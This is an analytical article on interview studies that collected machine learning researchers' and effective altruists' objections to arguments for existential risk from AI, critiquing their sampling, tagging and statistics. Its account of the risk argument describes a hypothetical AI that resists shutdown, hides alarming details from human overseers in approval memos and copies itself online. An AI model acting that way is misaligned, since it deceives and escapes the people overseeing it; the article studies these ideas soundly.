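# Interview studies and catalogs of researchers' objections to AI risk arguments

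## The risk arguments and the projects that collected replies to them

Some AI researchers and philosophers argue that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, but many people who know the technology well do not believe it. From 2022 on, a few projects collected these doubters' objections, usually through long interviews, and sorted them into lists. The three main projects, which share people and material, are Vael Gates's interviews with 97 machine learning researchers, Lukas Trötzmüller's interviews with 22 skeptics inside the effective altruism movement, and a website that drew on both. Effective altruism is a philosophical and social movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to benefit others as much as possible. Many of them rank AI among the most pressing problems, so skeptics inside the movement have usually encountered the arguments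 before.

The arguments concern existential risk from AI. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI and existential risk, describes an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent collapse would also count. The interviewers mostly had extinction in mind. Gates explained the term to one audience as the death of all humanity, and Trötzmüller asked people specifically about extinction.

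### The case for worry

In a June 2022 seminar talk at Stanford, Gates (2022) presented to computer scientists the argument that the interviewees had been answering. Without its examples, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. Developers will at some point build AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do.
2. Such a system may end up pursuing something other than what its designers meant.
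3. Whatever it pursues, it will have reasons to stop people from switching it off or changing it.
4. A system that capable, at odds with the people around it, could kill everyone.

People in the field call AI of this kind artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but definitions vary. In the talk, Gates used Wikipedia's definition, an AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can. The definition in the interviews was looser, something like AI that can do all current human jobs, including a chief executive's. The case for expecting AGI was based on a trend toward more general systems. Older systems did one thing each, such as translating text or playing Go, whereas Gato, a 2022 system from the laboratory DeepMind, used a single network to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Much of the progress had come from applying general methods with more data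 and computing power, and that had kept working so far. This is an extrapolation, so anyone who expects the trend to stop can reject the argument at this step.

The worry about designers' intentions comes from how machine learning works. Programmers supply data or a task, choose a loss function that measures how badly the system is doing, and run a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to reduce the loss. (In training by reward, the procedure increases a score instead.) They do not write out the rules that the system will follow. Designers therefore give the system only a measure of what they want, and that measure can differ from what they actually want.

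Gates illustrated this with a boat-racing game, Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to win races but trained it to maximize points. It ended up circling in a corner of the course, collecting bonus items as they reappeared, because that earned more points than racing. Human values are much harder to score than a boat race, since they differ between people and cultures, have shifted over the centuries, and have never been written down in a form a computer could use. Getting a system to pursue what people want is the alignment problem. The alignment argument, as Gates put it to interviewees, is that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Someone can accept the first claim but doubt that a small mismatch would hurt anyone.

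In the talk, Gates brought up the reply that a boat going in circles is a bug, which somebody would notice and fix by changing the score and training it again. Gates answered with instrumental incentives, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some subgoals help with almost any final goal, among them staying in operation, acquiring resources and improving oneself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. A capable enough planner would work that out even if no programmer gave it a survival instinct. If so, a system with the wrong goal would also have a reason to stop its makers from fixing it, and they might get only one try. The instrumental incentives argument put to interviewees was that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this too is dangerous.

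The argument depends heavily on this step, because without it misalignment is one more engineering fault, perhaps an expensive one, that people fix after seeing it. But in 2022 this step also had the least evidence behind it. The boat was a real, trained system, whereas Gates conceded that instrumental incentives did not arise in the AI of the day, which was too poor at reasoning and worked in settings that were too simple. The argument also needs the system to be an agent, something that plans and acts toward goals, and Gates presented that as a possibility rather than a certainty.

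Gates supported the last step more with a list of abilities than with an argument. An AGI could copy itself, earn money online, buy more computing power, rewrite its own code, and use synthetic biology to start a pandemic. The scenario involves no malice, and Gates compared humanity's position to that of ants, which people step on without hating them. Gates also did not expect commercial pressure to solve the problem by default, because it was unclear that AI companies had the economic incentive to get hard-to-specify human values right.

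### Asking how likely and asking why

Before these projects, most of what people knew about researchers' views on AI risk came as percentages. Gates cited a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues of researchers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. The median respondent, out of 352, gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within about 45 years. The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%.

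That 5% got a lot of attention, but readers can infer very little from it about what respondents were thinking. One respondent might give AGI a 10% chance of ever arriving and a 50% chance of causing disaster if it does, which makes 5% overall. Another might be certain that AGI is coming and give engineers a 95% chance of getting it right, which also leaves a 5% chance of disaster. A striking new AI system should worry the first respondent more, but it needn't change the second's estimate. Answers near zero are even harder to interpret, because a researcher might think that AGI is impossible, that testing will catch the faults, or that somebody will shut the system down.

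An interviewer can find out which it is. One interview can include both kinds of question. In a later set of interviews, AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI researchers, asked each person for a probability of extinction by 2100 and then spent most of the time on the evidence behind the view. But a questionnaire sent to hundreds of people has little room for discussing evidence.

The projects collected researchers' reasons partly because so few people knew them. According to Stanford HAI's notice for Gates's talk, *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022), society lacked an understanding of how AI researchers saw the benefits and risks of their own work. People in AI safety were not much better informed. One reader of the first published transcripts remarked that safety people, when asked what AI researchers thought of the risk arguments, tended to fall back on some version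 of "I'm not sure they've thought about it much". Reading the literature would have helped little. McLean (2024) justified interviewing safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* in the same way, saying that many opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations.

Collecting objections also had a practical motive. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) warned against treating researchers as a crowd of young people waiting to be won over. Gates thought that established scientists have more developed views of the world, and that changing one of their minds takes a dialogue in which the new idea must fit with the person's other beliefs. An advocate who does not know why someone disagrees will probably answer an objection the person does not hold.

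### Three projects with two aims

Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford with a doctorate in computational cognitive science, carried out the 97 interviews in February and March 2022. Eleven transcripts came out that May, and the talk, with interim results, on 1 June. The interviews were publicly described as research into what experts think, but they were also field building, which means bringing more people and institutions into work on AI safety. When Gates launched an outreach organization that July, *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2022) listed the 97 conversations under one-on-one outreach to researchers. Gates wrote in the post that the ultimate purpose was to get more very talented people into alignment research, particularly at doctoral level and above, where Gates thought others were neglecting recruitment. Gates thought that reaching this group required changing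 the whole field's attitude, since senior people rarely switch to a topic that their colleagues do not respect.

*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022), a smaller project posted on 18 July 2022, reported on 22 effective altruists who either denied that general AI could plausibly lead to extinction, leaving aside deliberate misuse, or thought that the movement overrated AI safety as a cause. The stated goal was to understand these people, not to debate them, and Trötzmüller raised counterarguments only where they helped to clarify a position. But Trötzmüller also recommended the post's list as a guide to designing better AI safety communication, and named Skeptical Science, a website that answers common arguments against climate science, as a model for future work.

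One commenter doubted that Skeptical Science was a suitable model, because it exists largely to rebut misinformation about a question on which climate scientists agree, and no such agreement exists about AI. The commenter suggested first finding out whether anyone had really answered the skeptics' best arguments. This seems to me an accurate description of the subject in 2022, and it reveals a tension in all three projects.

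A list of objections needs a reply to each one if it is meant to persuade skeptics rather than just to understand them.

The replies came from the website, *AI Risk Discussions*, which opened in February 2023. Its launch post, *“AI Risk Discussions” website* (2023), expressed hope that people would forward it to technical AI researchers. The site held 83 of Gates's transcripts and a statistical analysis by Maheen Shermohammed, based on Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang's labels for the interviewees' answers. It also had an interactive walkthrough, written by Trötzmüller with Gates's help, in which a reader picks an objection and gets a counterargument. *AI Safety Arguments* (Trötzmüller, 2023) describes the walkthrough's goal as "not necessarily to convince" but to lay out the common arguments on both sides and help readers understand their own position.

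Most of the identifiable money came from funders who already took the risk seriously. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, gave Gates $9,900 in February 2022 to study AI researchers' perceptions of safety, according to the fund's payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). Gates's new organization, the AI Safety Field Building Hub, produced the analysis and the website. It started with money from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. In *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, Gates (2023) also thanked Stanford University and two anonymous donors, without saying who had paid for what. Trötzmüller's post on the 22 skeptics names no funder. The Hub closed as the FTX money ran out. Its successor, Arkose, held calls with 311 machine learning professionals before it announced its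 closure in 2025 for lack of funding.

Neither interviewer was neutral. Gates told the Stanford audience that there was a very good possibility of dying early because of AGI. Trötzmüller believed before the 22 conversations that there was a substantial risk this century, and held much the same view afterward. This need not make the results unreliable, since someone who hopes to persuade has a good reason to get the other side's objections right. But the people who chose the questions and later wrote the counterarguments were all on the same side of the dispute.

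### Before ChatGPT

The timing of the interviews matters for interpreting the answers. Gates held the main set of interviews between 2 February and 4 March 2022, almost nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The familiar example of an advanced system was then GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020. The state of the art advanced soon after the interviews, when Google's large language model PaLM, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 and DeepMind's Gato all appeared in April and May. Gates pointed this out in June because several interviewees had said that AGI would need a different approach from deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind all of these systems. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for a weak form of general AI fell sharply that spring, to 2030.

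A few months later, Trötzmüller's interviewees were still arguing about GPT-3. One said that a program's skill at mimicking speech was no reason to think superintelligence was any closer, because such programs only capture statistical relationships and lack some further ingredient that is still unknown. By the time the website opened, ChatGPT had been public for two months, and the objections on the site were about a year old.

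## How 97 machine learning researchers were chosen and questioned

Gates recruited the interviewees by cold email. Ninety-two were researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, chosen at random according to the project's web page, *Interviews*. The other five were recommended to Gates. They were mostly senior people at particular organizations whose opinions about safety Gates especially wanted to hear, and Gates later remarked that they had thought about alignment an unusual amount.

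Of the 97 researchers, 86 were conference authors interviewed for an academic study overseen by an ethics board. The other 11, six more conference authors and the five recommended researchers, were interviewed separately and paid more. Gates doubted that the recommended researchers would have talked without the extra money.

### The invitation

Gates summarized the email in a comment under the first 11 transcripts. The email looked like an ordinary academic request and offered a fixed payment for a fixed amount of time. Gates, writing as a Stanford postdoc, described a study of how active AI researchers "perceive AI and the future of the field" and included two sample questions, one about the largest benefits and risks of AI and one about what the recipient would want colleagues to believe. The email did not mention AI safety. Gates explained in the Stanford talk *Researcher Perceptions of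 Current and Future AI* (2022) that it left out the risks of advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample. This probably helped, since an email about existential risk would have attracted people who already had a position on it.

In the same comment, Gates estimated from memory that the response rate among conference authors was "usually <5%". At that rate, 92 interviews would have taken more than 1,800 emails. Gates picked the names at random, but with so few replies, the people interviewed were not a random sample of the field. Gates thought the low rate had favored friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, to help, or to earn the fee.

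We don't know how the other 95% would have answered. Some may have ignored the email because they find talk about the future of AI silly, and others because they were busy, even if they worry about it a great deal. I would therefore treat the study's percentages as describing these 97 people and be cautious about extending them to the field. The low response rate is less of a problem for the list of objections, because even if some are missing, researchers did give the ones listed.

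### Mostly young, mostly academic

Eighty-seven of the 97 (90%) were men. The median age, estimated from the year each person finished a first degree, was 30. The 38 PhD students were the largest group, followed by 10 assistant professors and 8 postdocs. Only three were full professors. Gates told the Stanford audience that most of the interviewees were doctoral students in their fifth or sixth year, which somewhat overstates their share.

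Sixty-six people (68%) worked in academia alone and 21 in industry alone, while seven did both and three were at research institutes. About half of those with industry jobs were at companies with more than 50,000 employees. Fifty-seven people worked in the United States, nine in Canada and seven in Britain. The group was more international by origin: 11 had taken their first degree in China and another 11 in India, but only four were working in China. The median h-index was 8, meaning that a typical interviewee had eight papers with at least eight citations each. (This leaves out one person with an h-index above 200, who did not mainly work on AI.)

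Most of the interviewees were near the start of their research careers, and better-known researchers may think differently about the risk. Gates (2022) reported in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that interviewees who accepted both the alignment and the instrumental incentives arguments had higher h-indices on average than the rest. They also tended to be at higher-ranked universities, with a rank correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. A sample of more prominent researchers might therefore have been less skeptical. But this evidence came from a search through many possible correlations, with no correction for their number, and age itself made little difference.

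About 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Most had also not thought much about the world 50 years ahead. Many of their objections are therefore first reactions to an argument they had just heard.

### The conversation in order

The interviews took 40 to 60 minutes over Zoom. They were semi-structured, meaning Gates had a list of questions but could follow up, skip ahead or stay on a point.

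Gates first asked researchers what area of AI they worked on, then what excited and worried them most about AI, and then what they thought the world would look like at least 50 years in the future. Gates had not yet made any argument about risk, so the worries people named at this point were their own. They included bias, surveillance, military uses and another "AI winter", a long stall in progress. Most of what they said about existential risk came later, in reply to something Gates had just told them.

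The first core question was when AGI would arrive, if ever. Gates introduced it with a speech of about a minute, saying that deep learning had taken off in 2012 and that ten years later GPT-3 could do some translation, coding and math. With continued investment, talent and better hardware, systems might scale up until they were very general, or they might hit a limit and need a new approach. Gates then asked whether, either way, AI would ever be general enough to work as a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI". The speech allowed for doubt about scaling, but it also gave interviewees reasons to expect AGI.

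Gates then used the CEO AI as the running example. For the alignment argument, Gates imagined telling it to maximize profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Nobody knows how to translate such wishes into mathematics that a machine can optimize. Gates then asked for a reaction to the argument that very intelligent systems will not pursue "exactly what their designers intended" and that this is dangerous.

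For the instrumental incentives argument, Gates added a safety rule to the example. Humans must approve the CEO AI's big plans, and they want a one-page memo about each. Some plans fail because the humans read the memo and shut the system down. Most of the system's information won't fit in the memo anyway, so it leaves out whatever would alarm them. It does this because concealment raises its chance of reaching the goal it was given, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. Gates then asked about the argument that such a system will have reason to avoid being "shut off or limited" and that this too is dangerous.

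The CEO example made an abstract claim easy to discuss, but it also let people object to details the argument does not depend on. In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), a transcript in which the interviewee is an anonymous computational neuroscientist, the interviewee found it "pretty ridiculous" that a robot CEO would maximize profit instead of people's happiness. Gates's point was supposed to hold for almost any goal. One of the two most common reasons interviewees gave for rejecting the instrumental incentives argument was that designers would not choose such an objective. Some of them may have been objecting to the CEO example rather than to the argument.

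Neither of the two core sentences mentions extinction. They end with "dangerous", which could mean anything from bankrupting a company to ending humanity. The neuroscientist completely agreed with the alignment argument, then talked mostly about who would control such a system and about the corporations and governments that already abuse people. Gates brought up existential risk only after both arguments, when explaining what alignment research is. Someone could accept both sentences and still think extinction far-fetched, so the number of people who agreed with them doesn't show how many were worried about extinction.

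After the arguments, Gates usually asked whether the person had heard of AI safety and AI alignment, and then, in varying words, whether they would work on the problem or what it would take for them to do so. Gates also asked some interviewees about policy, the public, or what they wished their colleagues believed. In interviews toward the end of the study, Gates finished by asking whether the interviewee had changed their mind about anything.

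The timing may have affected some answers, because Russia invaded Ukraine partway through the main batch of interviews and interviewees brought it up. Gates thought the war might have made the world seem less stable to them, and it made nuclear war a more obvious alternative to AI as something to fear.

### Objections and replies

Gates wanted a dialogue and often responded to objections during the interview. In the neuroscientist's interview on 24 March, for example, the interviewee doubted that current methods would lead to general AI. The interviewee said that progress looked exponential, but so does the start of any curve that later flattens out, and that researchers barely understood why their systems worked. Gates asked whether people who expected scaling to be enough were misguided, and what else general AI would need. The interviewee suggested specialized hardware, systems that learn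 while acting in the world, and above all a better understanding of what neural networks do.

Gates countered that DeepMind and OpenAI had got results Gates would not have expected, and would probably keep making surprising progress whether or not they understood their systems. The interviewee granted that the results were extremely impressive but was "just skeptical", and added that a field without understanding will get badly stuck when it meets a serious obstacle. Gates replied that people who got stuck would start putting effort into understanding, and the interviewee partly agreed. Gates added that people had worked on AI for only about 70 years and had come remarkably far, so the money in AI would keep the field going even if deep learning failed.

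Gates gave three replies to this one doubt within a few minutes. The neuroscientist conceded several points but kept the conclusion, and said at the end that nothing had particularly changed their mind. The exchange is more informative than a ticked survey box would have been, because it shows that the doubt rested on more than ignorance of recent results. But a reader who sees only the neuroscientist's lines will miss the arguments they were answering. When the neuroscientist asked at the end what the interview was for, Gates explained being part of the alignment community.

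When researchers said that humans have alignment problems too, Gates often replied that humans are less powerful than the imagined AI and much more alike. When they said that someone could physically stop the system, Gates often suggested that it might foresee this and copy itself onto the internet first. A number of researchers wanted to talk about consciousness, but Gates tried to steer them away from it because, in Gates's view, AI could be dangerous without being conscious. That view is defensible, and avoiding the topic saved time, but the transcripts probably contain fewer objections about consciousness than the researchers would otherwise have raised.

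The speeches also changed. Gates explained in a comment on the method that the three core questions were there from the start, but the wording around them grew as Gates tried to answer researchers' comments before they made them. Later interviewees therefore heard a better-defended argument. An objection common in the first week could have become rarer by March because Gates had already addressed it in the setup.

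A transcript from the first day suggests how much the script changed. In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, Gates (2022) asked about motivation, hopes and worries, and outside perceptions of AI, and asked in one short question when AGI would arrive. The transcript contains neither the CEO AI nor the wording of the two arguments. Gates may not have settled the script yet, or may have seen no need to explain the arguments to Duvenaud, a machine learning professor who had already spent hundreds of hours on AI safety research.

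### Questions that some people never heard

Almost everyone answered the core questions, but coverage fell off sharply elsewhere.

| Question | People with an answer, of 97 | When Gates asked it |
|---|---|---|
| What motivates you in your work? | 22 | Early interviews only |
| When will we get AGI? | 96 | Nearly always |
| Alignment argument | 95 | Nearly always |
| Instrumental incentives argument | 91 | Unless earlier questions used up the time |
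| Would you work on alignment? | 55 | Less often with people who rejected the arguments or AGI; more often late in the study |
| What should your colleagues believe? | 41 | Mostly early on, with time to spare, or if the person seemed keen |
| Policy | 28 | Mostly early on, with time to spare, or if the person seemed keen |
| Have you changed your mind? | 58 | Mostly later interviews; seldom with people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have done so |

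Missing answers matter most for the question about willingness to work on alignment. Gates tended not to ask it of people who thought AGI would never happen or who found the arguments invalid, because it would have annoyed them. This was considerate, and sensible in an interview meant partly as outreach, but it concentrated the missing answers among skeptics. About two-thirds of the people who never accepted the alignment argument have no usable answer, compared with one-third of those who accepted it.

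Thirteen people were potentially interested in alignment research, which is 24% of the 55 who answered and 13% of all 97. If Gates was right about the skeptics who were not asked, the 13% figure is closer to the truth, though some people were not asked only because their interviews came early.

Among people who answered both questions, 32% of those who accepted the alignment argument were interested in working on the problem or already doing so, and 31% of those who rejected it were interested. These figures can't show whether finding the argument convincing affects a researcher's interest in the work, because only 13 of the rejecters answered and Gates had probably asked the more receptive ones about it.

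The question about changing one's mind has the same weakness. Of the 58 people with an answer, 24 (41%) said yes, and Gates acknowledged that the way the question was asked inflates this figure. Even if everyone without an answer would have said no, about a quarter of the 97 reported changing their mind on something within the hour.

### From 97 interviews to 83 transcripts

The 11 people in the better-paid batch had agreed in advance that Gates could publish their transcripts without their names. Two interviewees, Duvenaud and the computer scientist Michael Littman, allowed Gates to publish their transcripts under their names. Gates had not planned to release any transcripts from the 86 people in the main study, and wrote this when the first 11 came out.

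On 29 July Gates emailed the 86 to ask whether they would consent to an anonymized release and included two questions about whether the interview had affected them. Eighty-two replied, a much higher response rate than for the first invitation, and 72 of them consented. With the original 11, that makes 83. Ten people refused and four never answered, so the study's totals include 14 conversations that outsiders cannot check.

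In the public transcripts, Gates also replaced some passages with short notes in brackets. Duvenaud's account of when he first heard of AI safety, for instance, appears only as a note that he gave an early example.

The 11 interviewees in the first release were not typical of the full 97, because they included all five recommended researchers. When a reader asked for a list of common arguments and counterarguments, Gates cautioned that those from the larger group were generally less carefully thought through.

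## How the transcripts were tagged and counted

Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang did most of the tagging, with help from Gates, in MAXQDA, a program for organizing interview transcripts. They decided what the 97 researchers' answers meant and tagged passages with short labels such as "valid" or "won't happen". Maheen Shermohammed then grouped the tags into broader categories, counted the people in each category and drew the graphs.

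### From a passage to a percentage

The computational neuroscientist, for example, began the reply to the alignment argument with "Oh, I completely agree". Almost any tagger would mark that reply as "valid", though Huang may have tagged it differently. If it was tagged that way, the neuroscientist is one of the 55 people in the "valid" category, who make up 58% of the 95 people with an answer.

The reply on instrumental incentives is much harder to tag. In *Interview with cvgig*, the neuroscientist said that everything depended on the objective, that very simple objectives have pathological results in large, complex systems, and that "I certainly wouldn't do this". One tagger could call that valid because the neuroscientist expected such a system to go wrong, while another could call it invalid, reasoning that sensible designers would choose a different objective. The reply also doesn't mention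 shutdown, which the question was about.

The neuroscientist also gave a vague AGI timeline of "50 plus years" and, when Gates asked whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand, didn't know. The available categories were under 50 years, 50 to 200, over 200, and a wide range, and any of the last three would be defensible.

A remark's place in the conversation could also affect how it was counted. Eleven people were tagged as thinking AI is less dangerous than other large-scale risks, but that tag belongs to the discussion of the two core arguments. When asked earlier about the next 50 years, the neuroscientist said that climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was much more likely to cause a collapse. A tagger might have filed that remark under the earlier question and not counted it toward the eleven.

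Grouping the tags could also change an answer's meaning again. When Gates asked people whether they would work on long-term safety, some thought the question was about safety research in general and said yes because they already did near-term work. Huang gave these answers a separate tag, but the simplified data counts them as "no" unless the person also showed interest in long-term safety. Gates lists 35 people in the simplified "no" group, but only 30 people in the whole study had a plain "no" tag, so at least five of the 35 had said yes, thinking the question was about safety research in general.

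Gates had assumed this variable measured sympathy for the risk arguments, but later decided it probably didn't. Five to six months after the interviews, none of the 13 people tagged as potentially interested in alignment research reported doing anything new at work because of the conversation, whereas seven of the 28 people in the "no" group who replied said they had. Gates suspected that many interviewees had understood the question more practically, as something like whether they had room for a project close to their existing research.

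### One main tagger

Huang and Gates based the tags on themes they noticed in the transcripts and published no definitions. Readers have to work out what a tag covers from the quotations filed under it, and *Interviews* provides a sample of these. Gates corrected some of Huang's tags but did not check them all.

The tagging was also not blind, so whoever tagged an unclear answer could know what the same person had said elsewhere in the interview. A tagger who had just read a researcher dismissing AGI may have been quicker to read a vague reply about alignment as a "no". People who expected AGI were more likely to accept the two core arguments, with rank correlations of 0.28 and 0.27 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The connection is probably real, since people who think AGI will never exist have little reason to worry about it, but taggers' expectations could have made the correlations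 larger.

Gates went back over the answers to two questions, whether people had heard of AI safety and whether they had heard of AI alignment, and sorted them by hand into yes and no. This raised the number of usable answers from 87 and 93 to 96 each. These figures are probably the most reliable in the study, because the answers were simple and the interviewer reviewed them.

The usual check on tagging is to have a second person tag the same transcripts independently and measure how far the two agree. Raw agreement is misleading, because two people would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

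kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose a second tagger had judged the 95 alignment answers, agreed with the first on 80% of them, and, like the first, marked 58% as valid. Two people marking answers at random at that rate would both choose "valid" 33.6% of the time (0.58 × 0.58) and both choose "invalid" 17.6% of the time (0.42 × 0.42), so chance agreement is about 0.513. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.513) / (1 − 0.513), or about 0.59, which is moderate by a common rule of thumb.

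In that hypothetical case the taggers would disagree about 19 answers. Moving eight of those from valid to invalid would turn the 58% majority into a minority.

Raw agreement is even less informative for a rare tag. If two people each attach a tag to five transcripts out of 100 and choose entirely different ones, they still agree on 90, but kappa is slightly below zero. Kappa's correction for chance matters most for rare tags like this, and many objections came up in only a handful of interviews.

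The project published no kappa or other measure of inter-coder reliability for the 97 interviews, so the kappa could have been higher or lower than 0.59. Even a high kappa would show only that two people read the transcripts the same way, and they could have shared a misunderstanding.

### Counting anyone who ever agreed

Many interviewees said different things at different points. Shermohammed needed one answer per person to compare groups, so anyone who ever called an argument valid counts as "valid", whatever else they said. The separate lists of reasons for disagreement cover everyone who called the argument invalid at any point. Comparing the two sets of numbers shows how many people called an argument both valid and invalid.

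| | Alignment argument | Instrumental incentives argument |
|---|---|---|
| People with an answer | 95 | 91 |
| Ever called it valid | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Ever called it invalid | 58 (61%) | 51 (56%) |
| Called it both, at least | 18 (19%) | 15 (16%) |
| Called it valid and never invalid, at most | 37 (39%) | 40 (44%) |

Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, and 40 never called it valid, so at least 18 people called it both. The number could be higher because some of the 40 may have called it neither. For instrumental incentives, the same subtraction (51 minus 36) gives at least 15 people.

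The last row of the table shows the results under the opposite rule, which counts anyone who ever called an argument invalid as rejecting it. The shares counted as accepting the arguments then fall from 58% and 60% to at most 39% and 44%. Neither rule is wrong, and the project's summary that participants were "pretty split" is fair under both. But because the result depends so much on the rule, 58% is not a reliable estimate of the share of these researchers who were persuaded.

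An interviewee could receive both tags for several reasons. They might accept that systems will miss their designers' intentions but deny that this is dangerous. They might also agree politely and then think of a problem, or object and then give way when Gates replied. The published counts don't separate these cases. If many people gave way, the "ever valid" rule records them at their most persuaded, in a conversation with someone arguing for the claim. A tagger could record their position at the end of the interview, which would be more informative.

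Gates preferred a combined measure, which counts people as sympathetic only if they called both arguments valid. It is stricter than either answer alone, and Gates described it as more robust. Among the 68 academics with answers to both questions, 44% qualified, and people in industry were slightly less likely to. So even under the lenient rule for each argument, fewer than half of the researchers accepted both. However, the measure groups people who accept one argument and reject the other with people who reject both.

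### Timelines that add up to 118%

The published percentages for AGI timelines add up to 118%, which looks like an arithmetic mistake. Of the people who expected AGI, 32% said it would come within 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, 18% said more than 200 years, and 28% gave a very wide range.

For these figures, Shermohammed counted every timeline a person endorsed. The percentages fit a base of 72 people who gave a time frame. Sixty of them had one timeline tag, eleven had two and one had three, for a total of 85 tags.

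To compare research fields, Shermohammed gave each person a single timeline. Anyone who had ever given a wide range went into the wide-range category, and everyone else got the soonest date they had mentioned. This reduced the group expecting AGI within 50 years from 23 people to 19, or from 32% to 26% of the 72, because four of the 23 had also given a wide range.

The share who thought AGI would never arrive depends on the same kind of choice. Of the 97 people, 30 (31%) said "never" at some point, but nine of them also gave a date, leaving 21 (22%) who said only "never". The project checked four of those nine transcripts and found that "never" came first each time, so at least some of the nine were probably revising their view as they talked.

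### A tag that covers too much

The first reason listed for rejecting the alignment argument is that the problem will be solved in the normal course of AI development. *Interviews* notes that this was "a very heterogeneous tag". A broad tag applies to more people than a narrow one, so an objection can rank first because its label is vague.

Several beliefs could fit under this one. One researcher might expect ordinary debugging to fix misaligned systems. Another might expect companies to fix them because customers won't buy a product that disobeys. A third might assume that other experts are already working on the problem. Evidence that a system can hide faults during testing should worry the first researcher, but it doesn't address the second's commercial argument. The third might change their mind on learning how few people work on safety.

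The tag also overlaps with others in the list, such as the one for the idea that testing will catch problems before release. Someone who says "we'd test it, find the problem and fix the objective" could fit either tag or both.

A better scheme would record who is supposed to solve the problem, how, and whether before or after a dangerous system exists. Each tag would have a written definition, with examples of passages that fit and passages that narrowly don't. The scheme would also separate doubts about whether misalignment will occur from doubts about whether it would do much harm, and would record whether Gates had just suggested the idea. Two people could then tag a few transcripts, compare their tags, and rewrite the definitions where they disagreed before tagging the rest.

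### Differences between research fields

The study recorded each person's research field in two ways: from their own answer in the interview, and from personal websites and the interests people list on Google Scholar. The two records matched poorly, so some results depend on which one is used. The table gives the share of people in each field who never called the alignment argument valid.

| Field | Field taken from the interview | Field taken from websites and Google Scholar |
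|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 62% | 57% |
| Language processing | 57% | 58% |
| Deep learning | 55% | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 31% | 30% |
| Robotics | 20% | 38% |
| Near-term safety and related work | 17% | 18% |

Deep learning researchers look mostly unconvinced in one column and mostly convinced in the other. Shermohammed preferred the website labels, partly for two good reasons: they were more regular and came from a more experienced tagger. A third reason was that fields rejecting one risk argument also tended to reject the other, and this pattern was stronger with the website labels (a correlation of 0.55, against 0.43). This is weak support, because a gap of that size could easily be due to chance with only a dozen or so fields, and choosing labels for the consistency of their results makes the results look more consistent whether or not the labels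 are accurate.

Most of the groups are also tiny. Under the interview labels, six people worked on near-term safety, and one of them (17%) did not accept the alignment argument. Changing one person's tag would make that share 0% or 33%. If those six were a random draw from all such researchers, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from under 1% to about 64%. The error bars in the published graphs are narrower because they show one standard error, about 15 percentage points either way for this group. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero when everyone in a group agrees, as with the two people in long-term safety who both accepted the argument, even though uncertainty is greatest in a group that small.

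The robotics figures have the same problem. Using the interview labels, 20% of roboticists (one of five) rejected the alignment argument and 60% (three of five) rejected instrumental incentives. The group is too small to support an explanation for the difference, such as robots having off switches.

Gates called the field analyses "chaotic" and wrote that they "should not be trusted", but still used them to decide whom to approach next. Gates planned to contact more people in reinforcement learning and inference, and expected to be less interested in optimization and computer vision. The 12% of inference researchers who did not accept the alignment argument were again one person. The evidence for a real difference is strongest for computer vision, whose researchers were more skeptical of the alignment argument under both sets of labels, less likely to have heard of AI safety, and less likely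 to expect AGI, but there were fewer than 20 of them.

### Hundreds of correlations

Shermohammed also looked for correlations between people's answers and characteristics such as their seniority, country, university rank and field. A correlation usually counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would turn up less than 5% of the time if the two things were unrelated. But when many pairs are tested, some will meet this cutoff by chance.

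Row numbers in the published results suggest that the first set, which used the interview labels for field, covered at least 366 pairs. If none of the pairs were related, about 18 would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and the published list has 17. Shermohammed warned that it would not be fair to call them significant.

The comparison is rougher than it looks because the tests are not independent. Nine of the 17 results concern whether people had heard of safety or alignment. Five involve university rank, and two of those five use measures built from the other three. The expected number of false results is still 18, but the actual number can be much further from 18 than if the tests were independent, because one chance pattern can appear in several results. Some of the 17 may therefore be real, but their p-values are a poor guide to which.

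The strongest result in that set was the link between accepting both risk arguments and being at a higher-ranked university (p ≈ 0.002). In 366 independent tests, chance would produce at least one result that strong about half the time. The link is worth checking in a new sample, but it is too weak to guide recruitment.

The second set, which used the website labels, had at least 352 pairs. Of these, 26 had p-values below 0.05, where about 18 would again be expected by chance. Two of the 26 remain significant under the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 cutoff by the number of tests. In both, researchers in inference were more likely to have heard of AI alignment, but this doesn't explain why anyone objected to it.

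A smaller search compared the main answers with each other, about 36 pairs in all. The lowest p-value was for the link between having heard of AI safety and having heard of AI alignment. That link is largely an artifact of the tagging, because the taggers almost never recorded someone as having heard of alignment but not safety.

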